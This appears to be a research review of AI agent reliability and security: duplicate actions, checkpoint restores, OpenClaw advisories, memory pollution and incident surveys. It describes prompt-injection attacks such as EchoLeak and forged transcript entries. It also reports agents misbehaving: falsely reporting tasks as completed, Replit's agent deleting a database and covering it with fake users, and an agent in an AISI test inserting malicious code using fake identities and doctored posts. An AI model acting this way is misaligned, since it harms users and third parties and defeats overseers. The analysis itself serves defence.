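The frontier models have a large advantage in the top two rows, where the agent can look up what happened, but almost none in the last row. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check. Only an idempotency key sent with the first request can prevent that duplicate.

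When requests were delayed, the frontier models' rates still ranged from 25% for gpt-6-astra to 72% for grok-4.7. No model could detect the delay, so the lower rates probably reflect restraint about resending. In 84 episodes the agent never sent the request again, and 99% of these ended with exactly one effect. Not resending was the right choice because the delayed request always arrived eventually, but it would have left the work undone if the request had been lost.

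Being able to check whether an action had happened sometimes made agents overconfident. Frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of the unprotected actions they could check, but 13% of those they could not. When they could not check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened.

The percentages describe what happens after a fault. Li chose the faults and their timing, so the study doesn't show how often real requests arrive late or twice. The agents also did better because they were instructed to act exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, the rate of duplicates after delayed requests rose from 58% to 71% in the six models compared.

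### Waiting, keys and false reports

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the lookup's documented lag to pass after the error, but they needed to wait for the request itself to go through.

Li also tested software that makes the agent wait before checking. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait succeeded in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. With keys on every action and a small program to attach them, 94% of episodes succeeded, and they took a minute and a half.

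Offering a key on every action, with no other change, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes without anyone telling them to. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or invented a new one for the retry.

The agents usually gave the user no reason to suspect a problem. In 90% of the 1,279 main-test episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The model could at least have mentioned the uncertainty after a timeout, though it had no way to know about a double delivery.

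### What "81% of the variance" means

Li writes that the tool contract "explains 81% of the variance" in duplicates when a lookup cannot determine what happened. The contract is what the service guarantees about an action, such as whether it accepts a key, whether repeating it is harmless and how soon a lookup shows it.

To get this number, Li fitted a formula that uses the contract, the kind of fault and the model to predict whether an episode contains a duplicate. The formula scored 0.72 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing from the average rate and 1 is perfect prediction. Li then added the three factors in every possible order and averaged how much each improved the prediction. The contract accounted for 81% of the improvement, the kind of fault for 10% and the model for 8%. For faults that a lookup can settle, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%.

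The 81% is the contract's share of the variation that the three factors explain together, not the share of duplicates that contracts cause. It also depends on the mix of services in the benchmark. If all the services had the same contract and none accepted keys, the contract would explain none of the variation, even though adding keys would prevent most duplicates. Li's test, which added keys and changed nothing else, is better evidence of cause.

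In a separate comparison of four harnesses, the harness accounted for none of the explained variation on these faults, and duplicate rates ranged only from 26% to 30%. However, Li gave all four the same instructions and restricted them to the benchmark's tools where possible, which removed some of their usual differences.

Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout, before reporting the problem. When Li added this behaviour, the share of episodes with exactly one effect fell from 72% to 50%. No model can prevent these duplicates by being careful after a timeout, because it never sees the timeout.

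A safeguard meant to prevent duplicate requests also backfired. The model was told that the safeguard would check before any repeat, but the check could not detect delayed requests either. gpt-6-sol then asked the human operator less often, and its rate of duplicates after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

### Restored checkpoints

Many harnesses save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier point after a crash or a mistake. Restoring a checkpoint rewinds the agent's records, but it doesn't undo the payments the agent has made, the emails it has sent or what it has told customers.

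*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to a man named Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank sends the money. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls for a receipt, and the reply crashes the agent. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no record of paying, so it pays again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate transfer, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

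The bank checks for repeated reference numbers, which are a kind of idempotency key, but the check fails because the restored model writes its request again with a different number. A conventional program can be built to resend the same request, but a language model may write it differently, even at temperature 0, because of rounding differences in the numerical code. If the harness had created the number and saved it in the checkpoint, the agent could have sent the same number both times, and the bank would have ignored the repeat.

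Zheng and colleagues tried this in Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and simulated services. All ten runs with a restored checkpoint made a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without one did. These few runs show that restoring a checkpoint can cause duplicate payments, but they cover a single scenario and are little evidence of how often this happens.

The same paper surveys 12 agent frameworks and lists at least 45 reported problems with the outside effects of tool calls. Every framework had at least one, and none enforced exactly one effect per action. Users reported tools that ran again when LangGraph resumed a task, emails that CrewAI sent twice and repeated charges after retries in n8n. The list extends beyond checkpoints to an undo function in Cursor that reversed the work of unrelated agents. The list doesn't show how many runs went well.

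A restored agent can also regain a permission it has already used. In another of the paper's examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and an employee later rewinds the agent and redirects the same approval to a different customer. This worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

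### What a checkpoint leaves out

At a checkpoint, LangGraph and CrewAI save the task's progress, Hermes and Cline save mainly the project's files, and E2B saves a whole virtual machine, including running programs. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of these five systems, for 1,735 runs in all. They restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for five kinds of mismatch.

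| Mismatch after the restore | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint omitted part of the agent's own state | 67.2% |
| Saved parts came from different moments | 28.2% |
| The outside world had changed since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
| The agent took a different course when it ran again | 67.7% |
| An outside effect remained, but the agent's record of it did not | 2.3% |

The last row covers the duplicate payment. It is rare here because few benchmark tasks changed anything in an outside service. An agent that mainly sends emails or makes payments could have a much higher rate. Wu and colleagues counted a mismatch if it affected anything that could change the task's outcome, whether or not damage followed, so the high figures in other rows are not rates of harm.

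One staged attack on Hermes shows how a mismatch between the conversation and the files can do damage. An agent removes malicious code from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. Something then fails, and the user restores the files from before the clean-up. The malicious code returns, but the conversation still contains the passing scan result, so the agent releases the project as safe. A model could prevent this by scanning again if the harness reported that the files had changed.

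Changing the order in which a harness acts and saves its progress does not remove the risk of a failure between the two steps. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 tasks with outside effects, causing a failure between the action and the save. Recovery went wrong in 90 tasks when the harness acted first, typically because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it saved first, typically because it skipped an action that had never happened. Real failures will often occur at less harmful moments, but to recover reliably from this one, the harness needs help from the service, such as a key that identifies repeated requests.

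A harness can at least keep a record that restoring a checkpoint doesn't erase. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The school approves the purchase, and the agent authorises payment to one supplier, then restores an earlier checkpoint to compare another. Their checker uses a record of past authorisations that the agent cannot alter. It either returns every safe way to continue or proves that there is none. They proved the core of the method in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The guarantee covers only what the harness authorises, so the payment service must still make sure it doesn't carry out the same authorised request twice.

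### Restored conversations

Safely resuming a saved conversation also depends on the record being genuine. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a false entry to the saved transcripts of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three harnesses loaded it as a user message in all eight runs, as long as it had the right format.

To do this, an attacker needs permission to write to the user's files, which a malicious hook often has. Claude Code and Codex could also rewrite their own transcripts when the user had switched off permission checks. The experiment measured whether the false message reached the model, not whether the model obeyed it. A model might reject an absurd request, but it can't tell that a plausible one is forged. To detect the change, the harness would have to check the transcript against something stored where neither the agent nor its extensions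 can write.

### Errors halfway through a task

An agent can repeat an action even when no timeout or checkpoint is involved. Many agents write short programs that make several changes in a row, such as adding a product to a basket, creating an address and placing an order. If the third step fails, the first two changes remain. The agent sees the error, rewrites the program and often repeats those two changes.

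Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied such failures in recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. The errors came from the agents' own code, and nobody had injected them. In a sample of 200, the databases confirmed that 145 programs had stopped partway. Of the 143 with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. After weighting for how they drew the sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimate a harmful recovery rate of 24.6%, with an uncertainty range of about 16% to 34%.

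Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated something, four deleted the user's data, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30 cases, the harm remained when the run ended. A monitor that looked for repeated calls would have caught 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm in the wider sample.

These numbers don't transfer easily to current agents. Only nine of the 200 sampled failures came from models released in 2026, more than half of the 143 came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app. Better models could also prevent much of this harm, because the completed changes were usually visible. An agent that checks the basket before adding the product again can avoid a duplicate without help from the harness.

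### Who should choose the key

Even if every service accepted keys, someone would still have to make sure that a retry carries the right one. Leaving this to the model works well in some tests and badly in others.

Liu, Liu and Lu gave three models a valid key, and in some prompts also showed them an unrelated key that offered no protection. For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the results depended on how the prompt described the unrelated key. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the unrelated key was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". The other two models, Sol and Terra, always chose correctly.

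Agents that rewrite their own programs have a harder task, because they have to recognise an old action in new code. Trofimov and Novikov asked gpt-oss-20b to label each operation in a pilot with 17 failures. The labels did not noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated operations new labels. Li's agents did much better, probably because they were stronger models and only had to resend a single request.

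The harness could choose the key instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. A quick retry then gets the same key even if the model has no record of the first attempt. But a retry in the next window gets a new key, and two identical payments can get the same key even when the user wants both.

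Trofimov and Novikov checked how such a method would have worked on their recorded runs, treating calls with the same content as the same call. It would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. It would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 cases, for example when an agent emptied a basket and then needed to add the same product again. In all, it would have matched 100 to 118 harmful changes and at least 250 required ones, so a service that ignored every matching call would have blocked more than twice as many required changes as harmful ones.

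Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and keep it through every retry. This is the right goal, but the text of the calls and the model's labels don't always show whether two calls are attempts at the same action. The easiest case is a retry after a timeout, because the harness has just handled the first request and can reuse its key for the next identical one.

The harness also needs information about which services honour keys. In LIMBO's original setup, only two of the 11 actions that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key. The MCP standard lets developers mark a tool as safe to repeat, but only as a hint. Trofimov and Novikov's study of workflow failures, which examined 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry, lists eight kinds of failure. The standard has no complete way to express any of the guarantees that would rule them out.

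### Tasks that run later

A retry usually follows within minutes, while a scheduled task may start days after the user asked for it. Suppose a user tells an agent on Monday to send a customer a final demand for an unpaid invoice on Friday morning. The customer pays on Wednesday. On Friday the scheduler starts the task on time, and the customer receives a threatening letter even though they have already paid.

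If the stored task is a fixed command, the model is not involved in Friday's mistake. If it is a prompt, the model could look up the invoice first, but the prompt may not include the user's reason for wanting the letter. The user could have stored the condition with the task, and the harness could then check on Friday whether the invoice is still unpaid.

None of the studies discussed here measured how often scheduled tasks outlive their reasons. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) compared 19 representative studies of agent security, and only two dealt mainly with the layer that includes automation and outside extensions. The limited evidence available comes mostly from related problems.

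Permissions can outlast their purpose in the same way. An access token may still be valid after its task has ended (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). Scheduled agents depend on stored permissions because no user is present to approve anything. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 55 attacks, with and without approvals left over from earlier harmless work. The old approvals raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. The attackers had deliberately changed the circumstances since the approval, so the result shows that stale permissions are dangerous but doesn't measure how often they cause harm in scheduled runs.

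In tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed a background task from its list, but the process kept running. A model that rightly decided to stop the task would then mistakenly tell the user that the task had stopped. In the same tests, a scheduled task was still in place after Claude Code resumed a session. The task did not run in the non-interactive mode used, so the tests did not show that an outdated task would actually start.

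An agent can also be wrong about the time. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. A false date in a file had no effect in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock.

### Background runs that share a memory

The 2026 paper *Agents of Chaos* describes two ways OpenClaw works without a new message from the user. A cron job runs at a set time and can have its own conversation. A heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist in the main conversation. If the agent finds nothing urgent, the harness hides its reply.

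An agent can read an email at night and still have it in context when it answers the user the next morning. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. During heartbeats (scheduled background runs), the agent read posts that contained false claims about software security, finance or academic references, but no hidden instructions.

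In tests of several set-ups of the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw, the false claims misled the agent in up to 61% of cases when the user later asked about the topic in the same session. Routine saving moved the claims into long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and they influenced up to 76% of answers in a later session. The developers have since proposed removing uneventful heartbeats from the transcript, but this would not separate background work from the user's conversation.

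Better training could help, because the model decides whether to accept a post as true and often whether to save it. But it is the harness that mixes the two kinds of work and hides one of them from the user. Once a claim is in long-term memory without its source, even a model trained to verify claims has little to check it against.

Separating background work completely can lose information that should be kept. In the Hermes harness, scheduled jobs run as independent sessions without access to the agent's memory, so that their prompts don't contaminate it. *Channel Fracture* (2026) reports that this also blocks information the jobs were meant to save, which is lost without warning. A harness could let scheduled jobs save notes labelled with their source and date, and store these separately from what the user has said.

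Some teams take scheduling away from the agent. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes a system called Hive, whose agents used to stop silently or lose their context when they managed their own schedules. The operating system now starts each agent on a timer and restarts it after a crash, and the team reports that these failures ended. This evidence comes from one team, without a controlled comparison. A more reliable timer is also more likely to start outdated tasks, so something still has to check on Friday whether the customer has paid.

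## Flaws in the harness's own access controls

Ordinary code in the harness decides who may command an agent and what the agent may access. A flaw in that code can give an attacker the agent's permissions, for example if the harness accepts the attacker's commands as the owner's. The attacker then doesn't need a malicious plugin or relay, and doesn't have to persuade the model of anything.

The best-documented case is OpenClaw, an AI agent framework. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories that researchers filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Each advisory describes a flaw and, usually, its fix.

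### From a message to a command

People control an OpenClaw agent by messaging it through apps such as Telegram and Slack. A request normally passes through five steps:

1. A channel adapter, one for each messaging app, receives the message and checks the sender against a list of permitted people.
2. The gateway, a server that connects the other parts, passes the message on. Any program that connects to the gateway has to present a token, a secret string that works like a password.
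3. The harness sends the context to the model, which may request a command.
4. A command policy compares the command with a list of approved ones and may ask the user.
5. The command runs either in a sandbox or directly on the machine with the user's permissions.

The model takes part only in the third step, and someone with a gateway token can bypass it by sending commands straight to the fourth. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the default settings let commands run on the user's machine without approval. An outsider with a token therefore has the agent's permissions, whichever model the user has chosen.

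An outsider's request that gets past a channel adapter still reaches the model, but it looks as if the owner sent it. The model may refuse something plainly destructive, but it can't tell the owner from an impostor if both ask for last month's invoices. OpenClaw describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

The harness also does little to contain a flaw in one of its parts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that every part runs with the full permissions of the user who started the agent.

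These permissions often extend to other services. *ASTELD* (Li et al.) reports that OpenClaw stored its keys and tokens as unencrypted text, protected only by the computer's file permissions. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs, who found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet and leaking such keys. Fixing the software does not cancel a stolen key, so the owner also has to replace it.

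### A stolen gateway token

CVE-2026-25253, a vulnerability in OpenClaw, let an outsider obtain a user's gateway token. OpenClaw's control page, which the user opens in a browser, accepted the gateway's address from the link that opened the page, then automatically connected to that address and sent the user's stored token. A user who had logged in to the control page and later clicked a malicious link could therefore send the token to an attacker.

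The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. An attacker who obtained the token gained an operator's access, which was enough to change the sandbox and tool settings and run code on the machine. Users who had set the gateway to accept connections only from their own computer were still vulnerable, because their browser sent the token out.

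Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by having the page prompt the user to confirm any new gateway address, though the user may still approve the wrong one. The model had no part in the failure or the fix, and the agent could have been idle throughout.

### The 470 advisories by layer

Suwansathit and colleagues assigned each advisory to the part of the system where the vulnerable operation occurs.

| Layer | What it does | Advisories | Share |
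|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks and routes connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | Check who sent a message | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's requests into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | Separates commands from the rest of the machine | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Bring in third-party extensions | 28 | 6.0% |
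| Context | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | Provides files, network and shell | 3 | 0.6% |
| Provider connection | Carries text to and from the model | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | Pass instructions from one agent to another | 1 | 0.2% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories. In one flaw, which Li and colleagues list at 9.9 out of 10 for severity, the gateway accepted a connecting program's own statement that it had administrator rights.

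Suwansathit and colleagues also classify attacks by stage and by the kind of trust each attack breaks, such as trust in a sender's name or in a downloaded skill. They don't report how many advisories fall into each group.

### How many flaws involve the model

The three layers closest to the model (its context, the provider connection and messages between agents) account for 14 advisories, or 3.0%. In one of these flaws, the harness labelled instructions from another agent as messages from the user.

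The other 97% of advisories can still involve the model. The table shows where each flaw is, but an attack on another layer can begin with something the model does. The command policy, tool dispatch and sandbox account for 39% of the advisories, and many of those flaws matter only if someone first gets the model to request a harmful command.

A later advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), describes a flaw of this kind. OpenClaw let the model change any of the harness's settings that were not on a protected list. The list fell out of date as developers added new settings, so a model misled by malicious text could permanently change the rules for running commands. A model that recognised the malicious text would have prevented the harm, but the developers chose a fix that works even if the model is misled. They replaced the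 list with a short list of permitted changes and made the harness reject all others.

OpenClaw's handling of reports also lowers the share of flaws attributed to the model. The project acts on a report that malicious text can mislead the model only if the attack also gets past a policy, a login or the sandbox. Its stated approach is to assume that attackers can manipulate the model and to limit the damage.

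Users' reports suggest a larger share. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) identified 521 weaknesses in 162 Reddit posts and 180 issues from OpenClaw's public bug tracker. Access control was again the largest group, at 35.3%, but 16.7% concerned injection, which includes both malicious text that misleads the model and ordinary failures to check input. The researchers did not confirm that anyone could exploit these weaknesses.

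Access control was the largest problem in both collections, but neither shows what share of the flaws an outsider could exploit without involving the model.

### Separate checks

Suwansathit and colleagues' main finding is that OpenClaw checked trust separately at each call instead of at a single boundary that every request had to cross. Developers wrote each channel adapter independently, and many made the same mistake of identifying people by a name the sender could change. Of the 190 advisories filed by an earlier cutoff in February, 13 concerned this flaw. The adapter for Nextcloud Talk, for instance, accepted either a user's permanent ID or their display name, so a stranger who took a permitted person's name could command the agent. The project's tests confirmed that matching by name worked, but nobody had tested whether it was safe. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity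 check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

The other layers made similar assumptions about their input. In three flaws fixed in late February, the command policy checked each command's text, but the shell that ran the command interpreted the text differently. The harness also passed its sandbox settings to Docker, which provides the sandbox, without checking them. Anyone who could change those settings could let the agent out of the sandbox. The developers had to add a 208-line module to reject dangerous settings.

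### How modest flaws combine

Suwansathit and colleagues trace one combination of flaws through three pieces of code:

1. The code that opened connections to the gateway accepted an address from its caller.
2. The tool through which the model contacts the gateway also accepted any address, and connecting to an address sent the gateway token there.
3. The gateway let anyone with the token edit the list of approved commands, including the list that was supposed to restrict them.

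The advisories rated each of these flaws separately as moderate or high severity, but together they led from a single tool call to control of the user's machine. Each piece of code would have been reasonably safe if the others had received only trusted input, but no part of the harness examined the whole request.

This chain begins with a tool call, so a model that refused to make the call could have stopped it. CVE-2026-25253 gave an outsider the same token through the browser, without any tool call. Suwansathit and colleagues cite the advisory for that browser flaw when they discuss the chain's first two steps, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) lists the gateway tool's acceptance of unrestricted addresses as a separate flaw. This second flaw was published about two weeks later and needed its own fix because the repair for the browser flaw covered only the control page.

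Repairing one flaw breaks every attack chain that depends on it, but an attacker may have alternatives. If there are two ways to steal a token and three ways to misuse it, there are six possible attacks, and blocking one way to steal it still leaves three. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore recommend a common check based on who started each request and exactly what it would do.

Ordinary code scanners are unlikely to find most of these flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the code behind 217 OpenClaw advisories. With standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the flaws and CodeQL detected 13.8%. Rules written for agents raised these rates to 66.8% for Semgrep and 75.1% for CodeQL, but the test counted any alarm in a file that the developers later repaired as a detection, even if the alarm concerned something else. When Zhang and colleagues checked 50 alarms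 from their new rules on OpenClaw's current code, only six were real flaws.

### How far the OpenClaw findings apply

OpenClaw is an unusual project. It began in November 2025, grew extremely fast and connects to about 15 messaging services, each of which needs its own adapter. It also drew intense scrutiny, with 150 advisories in the last 12 days of February. The command policy's share of advisories fell from 24.2% in February to 16.4% in April while the channel adapters' share rose, so the percentages probably depend partly on where researchers were looking.

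A later count supports the general pattern. Zhang and colleagues found 602 advisories published by 15 May and analysed the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable code. The most common weakness was authorization bypass, with 77 advisories, and about a third of the 446 were critical or high severity. However, this count covers the same project and many of the same advisories as the earlier one.

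Advisory counts also measure discovered flaws rather than successful attacks. Li and colleagues cite reports from late March 2026 that about 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet and that more than 15,000 had known flaws that would let an outsider run code. Neither figure measures how many installations attackers broke into.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 coding harnesses for ten security features each. Of the 400 combinations of harness and feature, it confirmed that the feature was present in 205 and missing in 83, and could not determine the other 112. About half of the features confirmed present were off by default. The share was still 47% (83 of 175) after excluding automatic approval, which removes protection and so is safer when off.

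They then tested six of the harnesses with one model, GLM-5.2. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted commands lowered the attacks' success rate by 48 percentage points and hardly affected its legitimate work. Blocking network access lowered the success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the share of checks the agent passed on its legitimate work by 24.5 percentage points. In some tasks, the agent still reached a forbidden operation through another tool or command that the harness allowed. Most of these attacks worked by misleading the model, so the tests measure how well a harness contains a misled model rather than whether an outsider could command the agent directly.

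Other harnesses may have a different mix of flaws. *AgentLens* (2026) lists vulnerabilities in Roo Code, a coding extension, in which the attacker's instructions reach the model through a project's documentation or code comments. None of these studies sorts another harness's flaws by layer, so they can't show whether OpenClaw's percentages are typical.

Some security research excludes the harness's core. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places the agent's kernel, which plans tasks and manages their execution, in the trusted computing base. These are the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The paper studies attacks through outside content, plugins and malicious users. That is a reasonable way to limit a study, but the advisories give little reason to assume that the core code is free of flaws.

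The broadest comparison covers software for language models in general. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components and found 41 (1.4%) that an attacker could exploit only through a model's action. But they judged 2,772 of the vulnerabilities to be unrelated to language models, and the 41 make up 35% of the remaining 116. They also left unclear cases out of the 41, so the true number may be higher. These 41 flaws were unusually serious, and about half of them were critical.

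## What incident records show, and failures only the model can prevent

Many flaws listed in security advisories never hurt anyone. Incident records come closer to showing how much harm better software or a better model could have prevented, although people report only some incidents and often disagree about the causes.

### A survey of 52 incidents

To support their argument that the harness should enforce safety, Ng and colleagues collected 52 publicly reported failures of AI agents and language models. The failures date from March 2016, when Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay, to January 2026. Their sources were research papers, news reports, security companies, and public databases of vulnerabilities and incidents.

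They classified each incident by its main type of attack, then judged from the public record whether a harness with several layers of defence could have blocked or contained the failure. They coded 40 incidents (77%) as fully preventable in this way, 11 (21%) as partly preventable, and one as mainly a problem with the system's own goals. That one was CICERO, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. A harness for Diplomacy has to let messages through, and a false promise uses the same channel as a sincere one.

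The layers the paper considered were input filters, permission checks on tools, output filters, sandboxes, and monitors that follow the agent's actions over time. Its data files show how each incident was coded, but the paper gives only a combined total for all the layers. A breakdown would matter because a sandbox works the same way whatever the model outputs, while some filters, such as the paper's example Llama Guard, are themselves language models. If only such a filter could have stopped an incident, preventing it still depended on a model's judgement.

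Ng and colleagues describe the result as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each incident. They also note that accounts can conflict. According to press reports, engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent try to "delete and recreate" part of a cloud service before a 13-hour disruption, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI.

### What the survey did not ask

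The survey's main weakness is that Ng and colleagues coded what a better harness could have done, but not what a better model could have done. Software and training can often each prevent the same failure. Let *B* be the number of incidents that either could have prevented alone, *S* the number that only software could have prevented, *M* the number that only a better model could have prevented, and *N* the rest. Then

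*B* + *S* + *M* + *N* = 52, and *B* + *S* = 40.

The survey doesn't determine how many incidents a better model could have prevented. That number is *B* + *M*, which these equations allow to be anything from 0 to 52. If it were 45, at least 40 + 45 − 52 = 33 incidents would have been preventable from either side.

Hindsight also biases the comparison toward the harness. After an agent deletes a database, it is easy to name a rule that would have stopped it. The people who configured that agent had to choose rules for failures that had not happened yet, without blocking the work they wanted done. As with models, a fair comparison should include only harnesses that allow useful work, because a harness that refuses every command would prevent almost any failure.

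When a model declines a dangerous request or a sandbox blocks one, there is usually no incident to report. The 52 cases therefore also provide little evidence of how much harm models and harnesses already prevent.

### Five failures judged from both sides

The table below shows the results of two tests. The first, used earlier, is whether a different model could have prevented the harm with the same software. The second is whether different software could have prevented it with the same model, while still letting the agent do its work.

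Three of the cases are public incidents that Ng and colleagues discuss. The first is the earlier example of a database deletion during a code freeze, which Replit's coding agent hid with fake users. The second is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Planted instructions could make the assistant leak private data without the user clicking on anything. The third is the lawsuit Mata v. Avianca, in which a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The other two cases, the delayed payment and the plugin theft from earlier sections, come from experiments.

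| Failure | A better model at run time | Better software | Preventable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Could respect the freeze | Could require approval for destructive commands | Both |
| EchoLeak | Could ignore the planted instructions, though not reliably | Could block the route by which data leaves | Both |
| Invented citations in Mata v. Avianca | Could avoid inventing cases, or admit that it cannot confirm them | Could look up every citation | Both |
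| Duplicate charge after a delayed request | Can only trade duplicates against unpaid bills | Could attach a key that the service honours | System |
| Session-start hook that steals access keys | Cannot affect it | Could refuse to load a new hook without approval | System |

Ng and colleagues use all three public incidents to argue for the harness, but a better model could also have prevented each one. These five cases are illustrations and don't measure how common each class is. None of them belongs in the "neither" class, but a phishing email that a person requests under an innocent pretext might, since neither the model nor the harness can detect that person's intent.

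Even when both remedies could prevent a failure, one may work better than the other. For EchoLeak, blocking the route by which data leaves is more dependable than relying on the model, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions until a model follows them. For the invented citations, a lookup reliably shows whether a case exists, but a model or a colleague has to understand the case to tell whether it supports the lawyer's argument.

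In the Replit incident, a permission check could have stopped the deletion, because dropping a whole database is a recognisable command. The creation of fake users is harder to block, because adding records to a database is ordinary work for a coding agent and developers often want invented users for testing.

### When a harmful action looks like a permitted one

A permission rule can use only the information it checks, such as who is asking, which tool the agent is trying to use and what the tool will act on. If a harmful request and a legitimate one match on everything the rule checks, it will either allow both or block both. A stricter rule can then stop more harm only by blocking more legitimate work, and the same is true of a model that cannot tell a safe situation from an unsafe one.

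For example, a customer-service agent might be allowed to refund up to €200. One customer reports that a parcel never arrived, and another falsely claims the same. Both refunds use the same tool, amount and authority, so the harness can limit the loss to €200 but cannot distinguish the honest claim from the false one. The model has read the correspondence and might detect that the second customer's story keeps changing.

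Engineers can give the rule more information. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) proposes that every action should be traceable to the person who delegated it, and that authority should narrow each time one component hands work to another. This helps when someone can say in advance which uses are right and which are wrong. It doesn't help with the refunds, because the company delegated that judgement to the agent.

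A second model could also review each refund. That may well reduce mistakes, but the review would still depend on good judgement. Preventing the failures that software alone cannot prevent therefore requires good judgement from some model or person, though not necessarily from the model running the agent.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a case in which agents misused access that the institute had deliberately given them. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but in 10 of the runs they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

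Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not independent events.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

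No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. Thousands of legitimate programmers also propose changes to public projects every day. Bhushan calls what happened an authority failure, in which the agent could do more than anyone meant it to do, and distinguishes it from a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

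Better software could still have prevented this incident, because the task did not require the agents to post anything. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. It also acknowledges that some task prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The incident therefore belongs in the "both" class.

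The classification would change if the agent's job were to contribute to open-source projects. The agent would need an account, permission to propose changes and freedom to discuss them with maintainers. A rule could forbid additional accounts and a scanner might catch crude malicious code, but the agent could still submit a subtle flaw with a friendly explanation, using only the permissions its job requires.

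### The same scenarios with eight models

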